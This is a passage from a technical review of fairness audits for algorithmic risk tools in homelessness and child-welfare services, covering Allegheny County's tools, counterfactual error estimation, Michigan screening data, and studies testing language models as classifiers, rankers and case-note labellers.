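The same calculation for Black people gives 0.20. Without the people who took the fallback survey, the gap is only about 1 point instead of 3.8. Abolishing the fallback would not necessarily have closed the gap, since many of the people who used it would have had misleadingly low AHA scores, and other people would have filled their places.

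White people also scored higher on the fallback survey, averaging 6.1 compared with 5.1 for Black people. Cheng and colleagues consider the difference unlikely to be statistically significant in such a small sample, but by the averages and spreads they report, it is about three standard errors. The county had replaced the VI-SPDAT partly because it relied on what people were willing to disclose, and the fallback survey asks many of the same questions.

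The scores may not explain the whole difference in enrolment. Among people who took the survey, Black people had about half the odds of enrolling that White people had, after adjusting for score, data quality and eligibility. But only about 20 Black people in this group enrolled, and the 95 percent interval runs from a quarter of White people's odds to slightly more than equal odds.

Counting the higher score also gives an advantage to anyone who gets two scores. If two unrelated scores each give a 10 to one person in ten, the chance of getting at least one 10 is $1-0.9^2$, or 19 percent. Among people who took the survey, the two scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.02). The real advantage was probably smaller, because people with thin records tend to get low AHA scores. The rule has a good purpose, since a thin record doesn't mean a person needs little help. But a person whose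 long record understates their need may never get a second assessment.

An LLM classifier would also need a fallback for people with few or no case notes. Before launch, an agency could count how many past files in each group contain too little text to classify, then compare the groups' scores on both the classifier and the fallback.

### Eligibility rules and staff decisions

A high score isn't enough to get a place. Permanent supportive housing requires a disability, and some places are only for veterans, young people or people fleeing domestic violence. Chronically homeless people get extra priority. The federal definition of chronic homelessness requires a disability and at least 12 months of homelessness, either in a row or over four or more episodes in three years.

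These rules matter even among people with the same score. *DHS's Response to Eticas' Report* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2020) explains that chronic homelessness and veteran status break ties. Ties are very common because about a tenth of the people assessed get each score.

After the launch, 38.6 percent of White people and 35.4 percent of Black people in Cheng and colleagues' data were chronically homeless. White people were also slightly more likely to report a disability, while Black people were slightly more likely to be veterans. The researchers attribute part of the gap in service rates to differences like these, but they probably explain little of the overall gap. Even if chronic homelessness raised a person's chance of enrolling by 30 percentage points, the 3.2-point difference between the groups would add only about 1 point to the gap. Eligibility could matter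 more among people who took the fallback survey, but the paper doesn't report their eligibility by race.

Eligibility also does not explain every difference among people assessed with the AHA alone. Among those with the same score and eligibility, Black people had about 15 percent lower odds of enrolling than White people. Most of the assessments behind that estimate predate the launch, so it may largely reflect the old system.

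Adjusting for eligibility shows whether staff and providers treat equally eligible people alike, but it removes from the comparison any disparity that the eligibility rules create. Whether that disparity is unwarranted depends on how well the rules track need. For example, twelve documented months of homelessness may be a good sign of need, or may partly reflect who used shelters and met outreach workers. An audit should therefore report service rates both with and without the adjustment.

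Staff can also choose to use the fallback survey when it is not compulsory, as long as they record a reason. One common reason for White people was that they had used few county services, which does not by itself make the survey compulsory. Some of the racial difference in use of the fallback may therefore come from staff judgment.

Staff also use judgment when contacting people. At the time Eticas interviewed the county's manager for homelessness data, staff moved on to the next person after three failed attempts in a day, and they contacted people near the top of the list in whatever order they could manage. If one group is harder to reach by phone, it will lose places even if the score is perfectly fair. Neither the audit nor the later study measured this effect.

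The county could comment on a draft of the study but not block its publication. The main result is unfavourable to the tool, so the authors' ties to it are less of a worry than if the result had been favourable.

### What the county did after the audit

In its reply to Eticas, the department accepted that the tool slightly under-protected women. It said this mainly affected single women after the eligibility and priority rules were applied. It promised to monitor false negative and false positive rates by gender, review fairness data at least monthly and rebuild the model every year.

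The county replaced the model in November 2020, after about three months, and did not update it again until August 2025. In its January 2026 report on that update, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services still cites the Eticas review as having found few concerns about fairness. But the model Eticas tested was trained on assessments from 2016 and early 2017, and it lacked the homelessness component that now counts for half the score.

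The update also reduced women's share of the highest scores. In the county's tests, women's share of single people who scored 10 fell from 30 to 23 percent, and their share of high-scoring families fell from 83 to 71 percent. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (2023), a web page since updated by the county, shows a similar fall among people who scored 10, from 34 to 24 percent. Racial shares changed little, and the January report concludes that the update "does not substantially shift the allocation of resources" despite the fall in women's share.

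The county attributes the shift to men's higher risk of becoming homeless again, which could reasonably account for some change. But shares of high scores can't show whether the tool now misses more of the women who go on to have one of the outcomes, the problem Eticas found. The report gives no error rates by gender or race. It does give the share of cases that a score of 10 catches among everyone assessed, so the county could easily calculate the same figure separately for women and men.

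## What the recorded outcomes can and cannot say about error

An auditor can count errors only by comparing a tool's predictions with labels, so an error rate is only as reliable as the labels. If Allegheny County published the AHA's false negative rates for women and men, they would show how often the tool missed people who later appeared in jail, hospital or shelter records, which are an imperfect guide to who needed a home.

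*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several ways labels can go wrong, using the AFST as an example. The recorded event may be a proxy, as when emergency-room visits are used to measure housing need or a child's removal is used to measure harm. An agency may record the event only for people it decided to act on. Or the agency's help may prevent the event, so that someone who was in serious danger looks safe in the records.

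### Events that stand in for need or harm

An emergency visit requires both a health crisis and a decision to go to the hospital. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a crisis, but only 60 of them in Group A and 30 in Group B go to an emergency room. A tool flags half of the visitors in each group and none of the people who did not go. Its false negative rate for emergency visits is 50 percent in both groups, but it flags 30 of the 100 people in crisis in Group A and only 15 of the 100 in Group B.

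*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their health needs. The algorithm seemed calibrated by race when analysts compared its scores with costs, but in 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. They needed a separate measure of illness to detect this. An auditor who has only proxies can at least repeat the audit with several of them and see whether the gaps change.

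### Outcomes recorded for only some people

The AFST predicts removal after an investigation, so a child whose referral a screener closed without an investigation has no label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) uses 83,311 Allegheny referrals from 2010 to 2014, but the data include removal outcomes within 730 days only for referrals that screeners sent on for investigation. The developers' error rates for the AFST therefore leave out any screened-out children whom a court would have removed if someone had investigated.

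These gaps are more common for White referrals because staff investigated Black referrals more often. A White child in danger whom nobody visited counts as neither a catch nor a miss, so comparing error rates by race means comparing two groups that screeners had already filtered differently.

Some labels are the agency's own decisions. A model trained on past housing placements, for example, would learn to predict whom staff had placed. An auditor who checked it against those placements would count every departure from staff's decisions as an error, even when it was an improvement.

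### When help changes the outcome

In two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people, 300 would go to jail within a year if they got no help. Help prevents two in three of these jail stays and causes none, so the risk is 30 percent without help and 10 percent with it. In the past, staff helped 60 percent of Group A and 20 percent of Group B, regardless of risk. The recorded rates are then

$$\text{Group A: }0.6\times10\%+0.4\times30\%=18\%$$

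$$\text{Group B: }0.2\times10\%+0.8\times30\%=26\%$$

A model fitted to these records would rank Group A as safer. An agency that used it to hand out help would favour Group B, although both groups need help equally.

Error rates can also be wrong. A perfect tool would flag exactly the 300 people in each group who would go to jail without help.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 300 |
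| Flagged, but help kept them out of jail | 120 | 40 |
| Recorded jail stays | 180 | 260 |
| Recorded false positive rate | 14.6% (120 of 820) | 5.4% (40 of 740) |

The tool makes no mistakes, but its recorded false positive rate is nearly three times as high for Group A. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) argues that a person who stayed safe because they received help should not count as a false positive.

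The size of the distortion depends on how unequally an agency gave help. In Cheng and colleagues' housing data, the racial gap in service rates before the AHA's launch was 3.1 points. If housing cut risk as much as help does in this example, that gap would move the groups' recorded risks apart by only 0.6 points. A bigger worry arises once a tool works as intended, because high scorers then get most of the homes and have fewer jail stays as a result. A model rebuilt on data from those years will underrate people like them unless the developers adjust for the help.

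### Estimating the risk without help

An agency deciding whom to help needs to know what would happen if it did nothing. Write $X$ for the facts on record before the decision, $T=1$ for people who got help and $T=0$ for those who didn't, and $Y(0)$ for the outcome a person would have without help. The target is $E[Y(0)\mid X]$. A model fitted to all the records estimates $E[Y\mid X]$ instead, which mixes outcomes with and without help in whatever proportions staff happened to choose. Under certain conditions, the people who got no help are enough to estimate the target:

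$$E[Y(0)\mid X]=E[Y(0)\mid X,\,T=0]=E[Y\mid X,\,T=0]$$

The first equality holds if, among people with the same $X$, the decision to help was independent of $Y(0)$, a condition called exchangeability or conditional ignorability. The second holds if the recorded outcome of a person without help is their $Y(0)$, unaffected by what the agency did for others. Some people must also have gone without help at every value of $X$ for which the agency wants a prediction, a condition called overlap. In the example, 120 of the 400 people without help in Group A went to jail, as did 240 of the 800 in Group B, so the estimate for both groups is the correct 30 percent.

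Exchangeability is usually the doubtful condition, and it can't be tested with the data. If a case manager finds a home for a client because of a danger that never reached the database, the clients left without help are safer than their records suggest, and the estimate is too low. Case notes could narrow this gap because they contain more of what staff knew, but only if staff wrote them before the decision. Overlap fails wherever the rules leave staff no choice. Allegheny County investigates almost every abuse referral, so its records can't show what happens to such children without an investigation.

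The AFST's label also rules out this approach. Removal after an investigation is an outcome under the agency's intervention, so it can't be used to measure the risk to a child whose referral the agency closes. Coston and colleagues therefore predicted whether someone would report the child again within six months, which the county records whether or not it investigates. That deals with the missing labels, but a new report is another proxy, because it depends on whether someone decides to make one.

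Checking a model only on people who got no help can mislead as well, because they may differ from everyone else. Coston and colleagues estimate the average risk without help across the whole population as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat s_0(X_i)+\frac{1-T_i}{1-\hat\pi(X_i)}\bigl(Y_i-\hat s_0(X_i)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $\hat s_0$ is the predicted risk without help and $\hat\pi$ is the estimated chance of getting help. Everyone contributes a prediction, and people who didn't get help also contribute the error in their prediction. That error gets more weight if similar people usually got help. In the example, the weight would be 2.5 in Group A and 1.25 in Group B. The method is called doubly robust because, with enough data, its estimate is right if either of the two models is right. Similar formulas give error rates and calibration, but all of them still depend on exchangeability.

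The team tried this on more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline, treating investigation as the "help". One model used all recorded outcomes, and the other used only those of screened-out referrals. With the cut-off set to send half of the calls to investigation, the first model would have screened out nearly 50 percent of the cases in which a child was later removed, about the same as random selection, compared with 27 percent for the second. This comparison treats removal as a sign of real danger, so it assumes that staff and courts judge danger reasonably well.

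The second model also seemed badly calibrated by race when judged by recorded outcomes, because Black children were more likely to be investigated. It was well calibrated after the adjustment, so an agency that ran only the usual check against recorded outcomes would have rejected the better model.

Fairness corrections can do harm for the same reason. In a simulation by Coston and colleagues, the model began with a generalised false negative rate, measured against risk without help, of 50 percent in both groups. Equalising the recorded error rates raised it to 58 percent in one group and 64 percent in the group that had been less likely to get help. Oregon's correction also equalised recorded rates, so we can't tell from its published figures whether it made the tool fairer to children in real danger.

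### Near-random assignment in Michigan

When cases are assigned to staff nearly at random, researchers can measure disparity without assuming that the records contain everything staff knew. Michigan's child-abuse hotline sends each call to whichever available screener has waited longest, and local offices mostly assign investigators in rotation. Screeners on the same shift therefore get similar calls, so differences between screeners in what happens to the children come mainly from the screeners' decisions. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023) used these assignments in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* to measure unwarranted disparity between Black and White children.

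Their label for a child's potential for maltreatment, $Y^*=1$, is a new investigation within six months if the child stays at home. It is missing for children in foster care. With $S=1$ for calls that screeners sent to investigation and $\mu_r$ for the average risk among all children of race $r$,

$$P(S=1\mid Y^*=1,\,r)=1-\frac{P(S=0,\;Y^*=1\mid r)}{\mu_r}$$

The numerator can be observed because screened-out children stay at home, so only $\mu_r$ is unknown. If a screener's calls never led to foster care, all the children on those calls would stay at home, and their outcomes would give $\mu_r$ directly. Many real screeners have placement rates close to zero, and the team extended the trend among them to a rate of zero. It did the same for investigators, then averaged the gap among children with maltreatment potential and the gap among children without it.

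The screener data cover 206,570 calls and 162 screeners, and the investigator data cover 244,576 investigations and 814 investigators.

| Decision | Extra rate for Black children with the same potential for maltreatment | Relative to the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate a call | 5.0 points | 8% |
| Remove a child after an investigation | 1.7 points | 50% |
| Remove a child, among all calls | 1.1 points | 55% |

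Screeners' decisions accounted for 13 to 19 percent of the overall gap in removals, and investigators' decisions for the rest. An ordinary regression that adjusted for the children's recorded traits gave smaller gaps of 3.7 points for screening and 1.0 for removal after an investigation.

The answer can't be very different even without extending any trend. Whether every child in foster care would have been safe at home or none would, the screening gap is between 4.95 and 5.1 points and the investigators' gap is between 1.2 and 2.1. These ranges are narrow because only 2 percent of calls lead to foster care. The range for each group's risk is as wide as the share of the group whose outcome is missing. In Allegheny County's housing system, where about a fifth of single adults enrolled after the AHA's launch, that range would be about 20 points wide and of little use.

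Rittenhouse and colleagues could give only ranges for unwarranted disparity in Allegheny County, because screeners there don't appear to get calls at random. They also used a different label, which was whether a child left at home would be removed within six months.

The Michigan estimates also assume that staff affect later maltreatment only through foster care. Baron and colleagues found no strong evidence that an investigation itself changes the risk, although their estimate has a standard error of 3 points. By contrast, Zhang and Coston report estimates from the Allegheny data that investigation cuts new reports from 30 to 20 percent. The two studies measure different outcomes, and the Allegheny figure depends on exchangeability, so neither is conclusive. When the Michigan team dropped the assumption by allowing investigators to affect the risk they were judging, the investigators' gap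 was still between 0.9 and 1.5 points.

A new investigation is a proxy, so if people report Black children too readily, the label overstates those children's risk and the method understates the disparity. The team got similar results with other labels, such as a later confirmed allegation, but those also depend on someone reporting the family.

Most of the gap was among children likely to face a later investigation. Staff removed 7.9 percent of the Black children in this group and 3.9 percent of the White children. Among other children, the gap was about half a percentage point. Baron and colleagues suggest that White children in danger may be removed too rarely. That interpretation depends on separate evidence that foster care helped Michigan children in borderline cases, which may not hold elsewhere. In *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues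 (2024) found the same pattern nationally, with a gap five times as large among children at risk of maltreatment as among the rest.

Race records contain errors as well. In *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues compared investigators' entries with self-reported race and found that investigators had put 8 to 9 percent of Black and White children in the wrong category. These errors hid about 24 percent of the unwarranted disparity in foster care, so an auditor should use self-reported race where it exists.

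### Language models as analysts

An agency might ask a language model to write the code for a risk model or an audit. Zhang and Coston tested whether such code accounts for the effect of past decisions on outcomes. They didn't test language models as classifiers, so their results don't show how well one would judge a family from case notes.

For the child-welfare task, each model got a description of hotline data, ten synthetic records and a request for code that predicts new reports to inform screening. According to the description, investigated families were referred to services. Code passed if it estimated what the risk would be without an investigation, for instance by training only on screened-out cases. Another language model graded the code without running it, and its grades matched a human grader's on 104 of 105 responses in the main check of the newer models.

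Without further guidance, none of the 169 usable responses from six older models passed. Of the 150 responses from five newer models, 34 passed, or 23 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 24 times out of 30, Claude Fable 5.1 seven times and GPT-6 Sol three times, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never passed. In 57 percent of the newer models' responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code didn't fix it. Most of these responses explicitly warned that the predictions were not risks without intervention, but an analyst who read only the code would miss the warning.

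Given a plain description of how screening can affect later outcomes, every newer model passed every time, while the older models passed about half the time. When the target, the assumption and the procedure were all spelled out, 99 to 100 percent of responses passed in both sets of models.

The same distortion can affect an LLM classifier. A classifier trained on past cases would learn it from the recorded outcomes. If the classifier worked only from written instructions, it wouldn't learn the distortion, but an auditor who scored it against those outcomes would still get distorted error rates. Correct code also doesn't show that exchangeability holds. When Zhang and Coston told the newer models to train only on screened-out cases, all of them did, but only 36 percent of the child-welfare responses named any condition the method requires. Someone who knows how screeners made their decisions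 has to judge whether those conditions are plausible.

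## Tests of language models on social-service cases

Researchers have tested language models on tasks an agency might give them: predicting where a homeless person will end up living, ranking households for housing, and labelling or summarising case notes. Most of these studies measure accuracy or consistency and don't compare results between groups. A small study of street-outreach records comes closest to an audit of a language-model classifier.

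### Predicting housing from outreach records

Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, used records of 471 people whom a non-profit's outreach workers saw at least once a month from 2019 to 2021. The model had to predict the highest of four housing levels each person reached by 2021: still on the streets; another temporary place, such as a hospital; a shelter or transitional housing; or permanent supportive housing. The team turned each person's record, including race and gender, into text for the model, and in some versions added a language model's summary of the outreach workers' earlier notes.

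The team tested two of Meta's Llama models, with 17 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The team calls both Llama 3, but that family has no 17-billion version, so the smaller one was probably a Llama 4 model. The team tested both models with instructions alone, and also tested the larger one after training it on past cases. For comparison, it trained a random forest, a standard statistical model that combines many decision trees, on the same records without the notes.

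With four possible answers, an auditor has to compare groups at each level. Let $Y$ be the level a person reached, $\hat Y$ the predicted level, $c$ one of the four levels and $g$ a group. Lee and colleagues' measures are

$$\text{parity gap}=\left|P(\hat Y=c\mid g)-P(\hat Y=c)\right|$$

$$\text{equal-opportunity gap}=\left|P(\hat Y=c\mid Y=c,\,g)-P(\hat Y=c\mid Y=c)\right|$$

The parity gap compares how often the model predicts a level for one group with how often it predicts that level for everyone. The equal-opportunity gap compares true positive rates, meaning the share of people who reached that level whom the model classified correctly (one minus the false negative rate). The table gives the largest gap across all levels and groups, in percentage points. The groups were defined by sex (men and women) and race (White, Black and other).

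| Model | Accuracy | Largest parity gap | Largest equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 61.2% | 14.7 | 17.4 |
| 17B, instructions only | 33.1% | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| 17B, instructions and summaries | 47.0% | 7.4 | 12.5 |
| 70B, instructions only | 23.2% | 7.9 | 11.2 |
| 70B, instructions and summaries | 30.8% | 9.2 | 10.9 |
| 70B, trained | 70.2% | 11.0 | 20.9 |
| 70B, trained, with summaries | 68.6% | 8.1 | 9.7 |

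Training made the larger model much more accurate but widened its largest equal-opportunity gap to 20.9 points. Adding summaries cut that gap to 9.7 points but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that a trained model with summaries can be more accurate and fairer than the random forest.

The test is too small to establish either result. The team kept 15 percent of the records for testing, which is about 71 people. The published accuracies don't correspond to whole numbers of people out of 71, so they may be averages of several runs. With 71 people, an accuracy of 70 percent has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the random forest's 61 percent falls within that range. The drop in accuracy from adding summaries is equivalent to misclassifying about one more person.

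The gaps between groups are even less certain. The data had roughly four men for every woman, so the test set had about 14 women, spread over four levels. Suppose 25 people in the test set reached a shelter, five of them women. If the model's prediction changes for one of those women, the women's true positive rate moves by 20 points, the overall rate by 4 and the gap between them by 16, which is more than the entire 11-point improvement from adding summaries.

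The study's worst result may have the same explanation. When the team also instructed the trained model to focus on each person's best housing before 2019, accuracy stayed at 68.6 percent but the largest gap rose to 47 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that the instruction disrupted a balance the model had learned. But if only two women had reached a given level, changing the answer for one of them would move the women's rate by 50 points.

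The equal-opportunity measure also makes women look closer to men than they are, because the overall rate it compares them with is mostly men's. If women are a share $w$ of the people who reached a level, then

$$\text{women's gap}=(1-w)\times\left|\text{men's rate}-\text{women's rate}\right|$$

With $w=0.2$, a women's gap of 20.9 points would mean a 26-point difference between women and men. An auditor should report the rate for each group and the number of people it is based on.

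An inaccurate model can also have small gaps. Given only instructions, the 70B model was right 23 percent of the time, worse than picking one of the four levels at random, but its largest equal-opportunity gap was about half that of the trained model. The untrained models tended to predict "shelter or transitional housing", and a model that predicted this for everyone would have no gap on either measure.

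The label is the housing people got rather than the housing they needed, as with any model trained on past placements, and a larger test would not fix that. The best predictor in the random forest was a person's best housing before 2019. Adding that fact to the instructions raised the untrained 17B model's accuracy from 33 to 61.5 percent, about the same as the random forest's. Much of the apparent skill therefore comes from information about who had been housed before. Equal true positive rates would not make such a model fair, because staff could use a correct prediction that a woman will stay on the streets to pass her over.

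### Ranking households for housing

A ranking should not change when an agency reruns the model. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Street-Level AI*, using assessments from St. Louis for 2021 to 2024. They used two models small enough to run on their own computers, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion. Each model read two households' answers to the VI-SPDAT and chose which household to prioritise for transitional housing, leaving the other with emergency shelter. The team did this for a random 40 percent of all pairs, combined the choices into a ranking, and repeated the process.

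The table shows how closely the rankings agreed, as rank correlations. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| | Llama, two runs | DeepSeek, two runs | Llama and VI-SPDAT | DeepSeek and VI-SPDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| 698 families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| 561 young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

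Each run may have used different pairs, but that alone can't explain such low agreement. A single adult appeared in about 130 comparisons per run. Treat the ranking as a simple count of wins, and let $\sigma$ be the spread in households' underlying chances of winning a comparison. The correlation between two runs should then be roughly

$$\rho\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+0.25/130}$$

For Llama's value of 0.25, $\sigma$ is about 2.5 percentage points. Nearly every household therefore had between a 45 and a 55 percent chance of winning a typical comparison, which means the households' answers hardly affected the model's choices.

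The disagreement with the VI-SPDAT counts less against the models, because the survey itself barely predicted later jail or hospital stays in Los Angeles, and the instructions in St. Louis did not specify whether to favour the neediest household or the one that would benefit most. Pokharel and colleagues also checked the rankings against who later received intensive housing help. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT had an AUC of 0.69, Llama about 0.62 and DeepSeek about 0.52. For families and young people, none of the rankings predicted well who received this help.

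Larger models repeated their answers more often on an easier task. The team gave eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, ten pairs of published household profiles and asked about each pair ten times. Each model mostly gave the same answer for a given pair. But the models favoured the household at higher risk of returning to homelessness in some pairs and the one at lower risk in others, as untrained volunteers had done in an earlier experiment.

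A follow-up by Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separates two kinds of consistency. One is whether repeated runs give similar rankings. The other is whether the choices within a run fit together. If a model puts household A above B, B above C and C above A, no ranking can respect all three choices. Let $r$ be the share of all groups of three that form such a loop. For a large number of households, the standard coefficient of consistency is about

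$$\zeta\approx1-4r$$

Tossing a coin for every pair produces a loop in a quarter of all groups of three, so $\zeta$ is close to 0. A model with no loops scores 1.

The researchers tested small Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models on the St. Louis data and on emergency-room records. Llama's choices were the most consistent with one another in all four datasets. Qwen's rankings changed least between runs, but in three of the four datasets it also had the most loops, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Collecting more comparisons makes repeated rankings more alike without making any single choice more sensible, so an agency that checks only whether the ranking is stable could be reassured merely because it collected many comparisons.

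Neither study compared racial or gender groups, and Pokharel and colleagues point out that their checks can't detect perfectly consistent bias. Instability still matters for a disparity audit because, if a model's rankings change this much, the racial gap in one run is partly due to chance. The auditor needs several runs to separate chance from a lasting difference. In the 2025 study, unanswered survey questions were also among the strongest influences on some rankings, which could produce a racial gap if one group skips more questions.

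### Adding case notes to a risk score

Child-protection notes contain far more detail than database fields do. For *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services*, Field, Coston and colleagues (2023) had access to 3.1 million of these notes from an unnamed county. They used older language tools, not chatbots, so their results are more informative about the notes than about current models.

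The team added 1,000 weighted words from the notes to the 818 database fields already used by a random forest that predicted whether a child would be removed within two years. Across all 14,417 test records, the notes made little difference to accuracy, and the gap between Black and White children's false positive rates shrank slightly. But only 4,133 of those records had any notes, and the results for that group are less reassuring.

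| | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| All records: gap in false positive rate, Black minus White | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| Records with notes: false positive rate | 31.8% | 40.3% |
| Records with notes: false negative rate | 40.5% | 29.8% |
| Records with notes: gap in false positive rate, Black minus White | 2.7 points | 6.2 points |

The model treated the presence of notes as a sign of risk. It flagged more of the children whom courts later removed, but also many more who stayed at home, and these extra false positives disproportionately affected Black children. Field and colleagues conclude that text did not increase overall measures of unfairness. That is true of the full test set, but the racial gap more than doubled for families with a recent history of contact. An auditor of an LLM classifier should report error rates separately for people with and without notes, because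 the text can affect only those who have notes.

The notes about White families more often mentioned heroin, methadone and treatment, while those about Black families more often mentioned housing and physical punishment. Some differences were only in wording, such as "whooped" instead of "spanked", partly because workers quote the people they interview. A classifier that reacted differently to those two words could treat Black and White families differently even after the agency had removed all names and mentions of race.

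The clearest racial difference appeared in software that finds people's names in text, which a caseworker could use to look for relatives able to take in a child. In referral notes, spaCy, a popular free tool, found 68.0 percent of Black clients' first names and 76.5 percent of White clients'. The best tool found 97.2 and 98.3 percent, so it still missed Black clients' names about 1.6 times as often. If the software misses a grandmother's name, the child could be placed with strangers. An audit of risk scores alone would not detect this effect on foster placement.

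### Labelling notes in long cases

In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child-welfare agency. They used Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) to classify whether each case note showed progress on a goal in the family's service plan, such as a parent attending addiction treatment. A researcher labelled the same 6,031 notes from 100 families by hand and asked agency staff about the unclear ones.

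The model missed 13 to 15 percent of the relevant notes regardless of case length. Its false positive rate was 26.5 percent in the shortest quarter of cases, 47.0 percent in cases lasting 233 to 387 days, and 38.2 percent in the longest. In long cases, new problems had often made the original plan outdated, and the model tended to classify work on those problems as progress on the old goals. Removing names to protect privacy also caused errors, because the model could no longer identify which parent had done what.

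Moon and colleagues did not compare families by race or gender, but errors that depend on the length of a case can produce a disparity on their own. If a share $p$ of notes truly shows progress, the model will report progress in a share

$$p\,(1-\text{FNR})+(1-p)\,\text{FPR}$$

With $p=0.5$, that is about 56 percent for the shortest cases and 66 percent for those lasting 233 to 387 days. If one group's cases usually last longer, its families will seem to be making more progress when they aren't.

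The same problem can distort research on disparities. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) uses language-model labels of this kind to compare families served by inner-city and outer-city teams in Toronto. It relies on Moon and colleagues' validation, which reports errors by length of case but not by team. A difference between the teams could therefore come partly from errors in the labels. Comparing the labels with a hand-labelled sample from each team would test for this.

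### What swap tests can show

A swap test changes only a name, group term or dialect in a record and checks whether the output changes. It needs no outcome data, so an agency can run one before using the model on anyone. Liu, So and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to housing advice in *Racial Steering by Large Language Models*, testing GPT-4 with 168,000 prompts that varied traits such as race and family status. They found that GPT-4 steered minority home-seekers towards neighbourhoods with fewer opportunities.

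*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) is the most relevant example from social care. Rickman took descriptions of older people's care needs written by social workers in London and used a language model to make a version of each with the gender changed. He discarded pairs that differed in anything else, which left 617. Each of four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

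Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) showed no significant gender differences in topics or words, but Google's Gemma (7 billion) did. Gemma used about 5 percent more physical-health terms and 8 percent more mental-health terms for men, and described men as "unable" to do something 373 times, compared with 276 for women. In one pair, Gemma wrote that the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and that the woman had "health complications". Invented diagnoses were extremely rare, so the difference came mainly from what Gemma left out for women.

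Rickman measured the wording of the summaries and did not test whether staff would give women less care. But an LLM classifier that read Gemma's summaries instead of the full notes would have less evidence of women's needs. Lee and colleagues' trained model also read summaries, and they don't report whether those summaries left out different things for men and women. An agency that feeds summaries to a classifier should run the swap test on the summariser and classifier together.

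Other swap tests measure decisions directly. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 language models choose between two invented people in scenarios that included child custody, rental applications and evictions. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the gender labels swapped. When being chosen was good for the person, the models picked the woman 56.4 percent of the time. This fell to 54.1 percent when the gender field was deleted but the names were kept. When being chosen was bad for the person, as in an eviction, the models picked the woman 48.7 percent of the time. Differences by ethnicity were tiny.

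The order of the documents mattered about as much as gender. In the favourable scenarios, the models chose the person listed first 57.2 percent of the time. If an agency compares applicants in pairs and always lists the earlier arrival first, it gives that person an unintended advantage. Rozado notes that in an earlier study of résumés, models preferred women when choosing between two résumés but not when rating each one separately. A hotline that scores one referral at a time therefore needs a swap test that also scores referrals one at a time.

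Other models show larger effects. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compares decisions with and without information on race and gender. Including this information moved GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 on the log-odds scale, enough to move a 50 percent chance of "yes" to 98 or 2 percent. For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 1.34, enough to move 50 percent to 79 or 21 percent. Many of these shifts didn't consistently favour or disfavour one group, but some groups received more favourable answers overall.

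Researchers have also begun to test explicit labels separately from hints, because a model can be unbiased when a prompt states a person's race but biased when the prompt only implies it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tests GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models on patient descriptions that differ only in race and sex, covering four races and two sexes. It also tests descriptions in which only the name suggests the patient's identity. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) tested implied race with invented scenarios about girls and found bias against Black girls in every scenario, though its strength varied by model.

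### Why passing a swap test is not enough

Suppose a classifier passes every swap test, so its answer $f(x)$ depends only on the rest of the record, $x$, and never on the group. With $f(x)=1$ for a flag and 0 otherwise, its false negative rate for group $g$ is

$$\text{FNR}_g=\sum_x P(x\mid Y=1,\,g)\,\bigl[1-f(x)\bigr]$$

The group no longer appears in $f$, but it still appears in $P(x\mid Y=1,g)$, the distribution of records among people in that group who had the outcome. If this distribution differs between groups, the error rates can too.

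Suppose 100 people in each of two groups will be hospitalized if they don't get housing. Case notes clearly show this risk for 80 people in Group A but only 60 in Group B, whose members tell staff less about their health. A classifier flags those 140 people and misses the other 60. Changing the group listed on a record never changes the classifier's output, but its false negative rate is 20 percent in Group A and 40 percent in Group B.

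A swap test and a comparison of error rates measure different things, so an agency can't substitute one for the other. Among the older tools, swapping a child's race would never change an AFST score, yet the AFST's false positive rates differed by race. Oregon's corrected tool had separate cut-offs, so swapping race would change some children's scores, but those cut-offs made the recorded error rates more equal.

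Swap tests also leave out cases where the swap would change the situation. For this reason, Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific parts of the body. Housing and child-welfare records often mention pregnancies and violent partners, so a gender swap test would skip many of the women whose cases an agency most needs to judge correctly.

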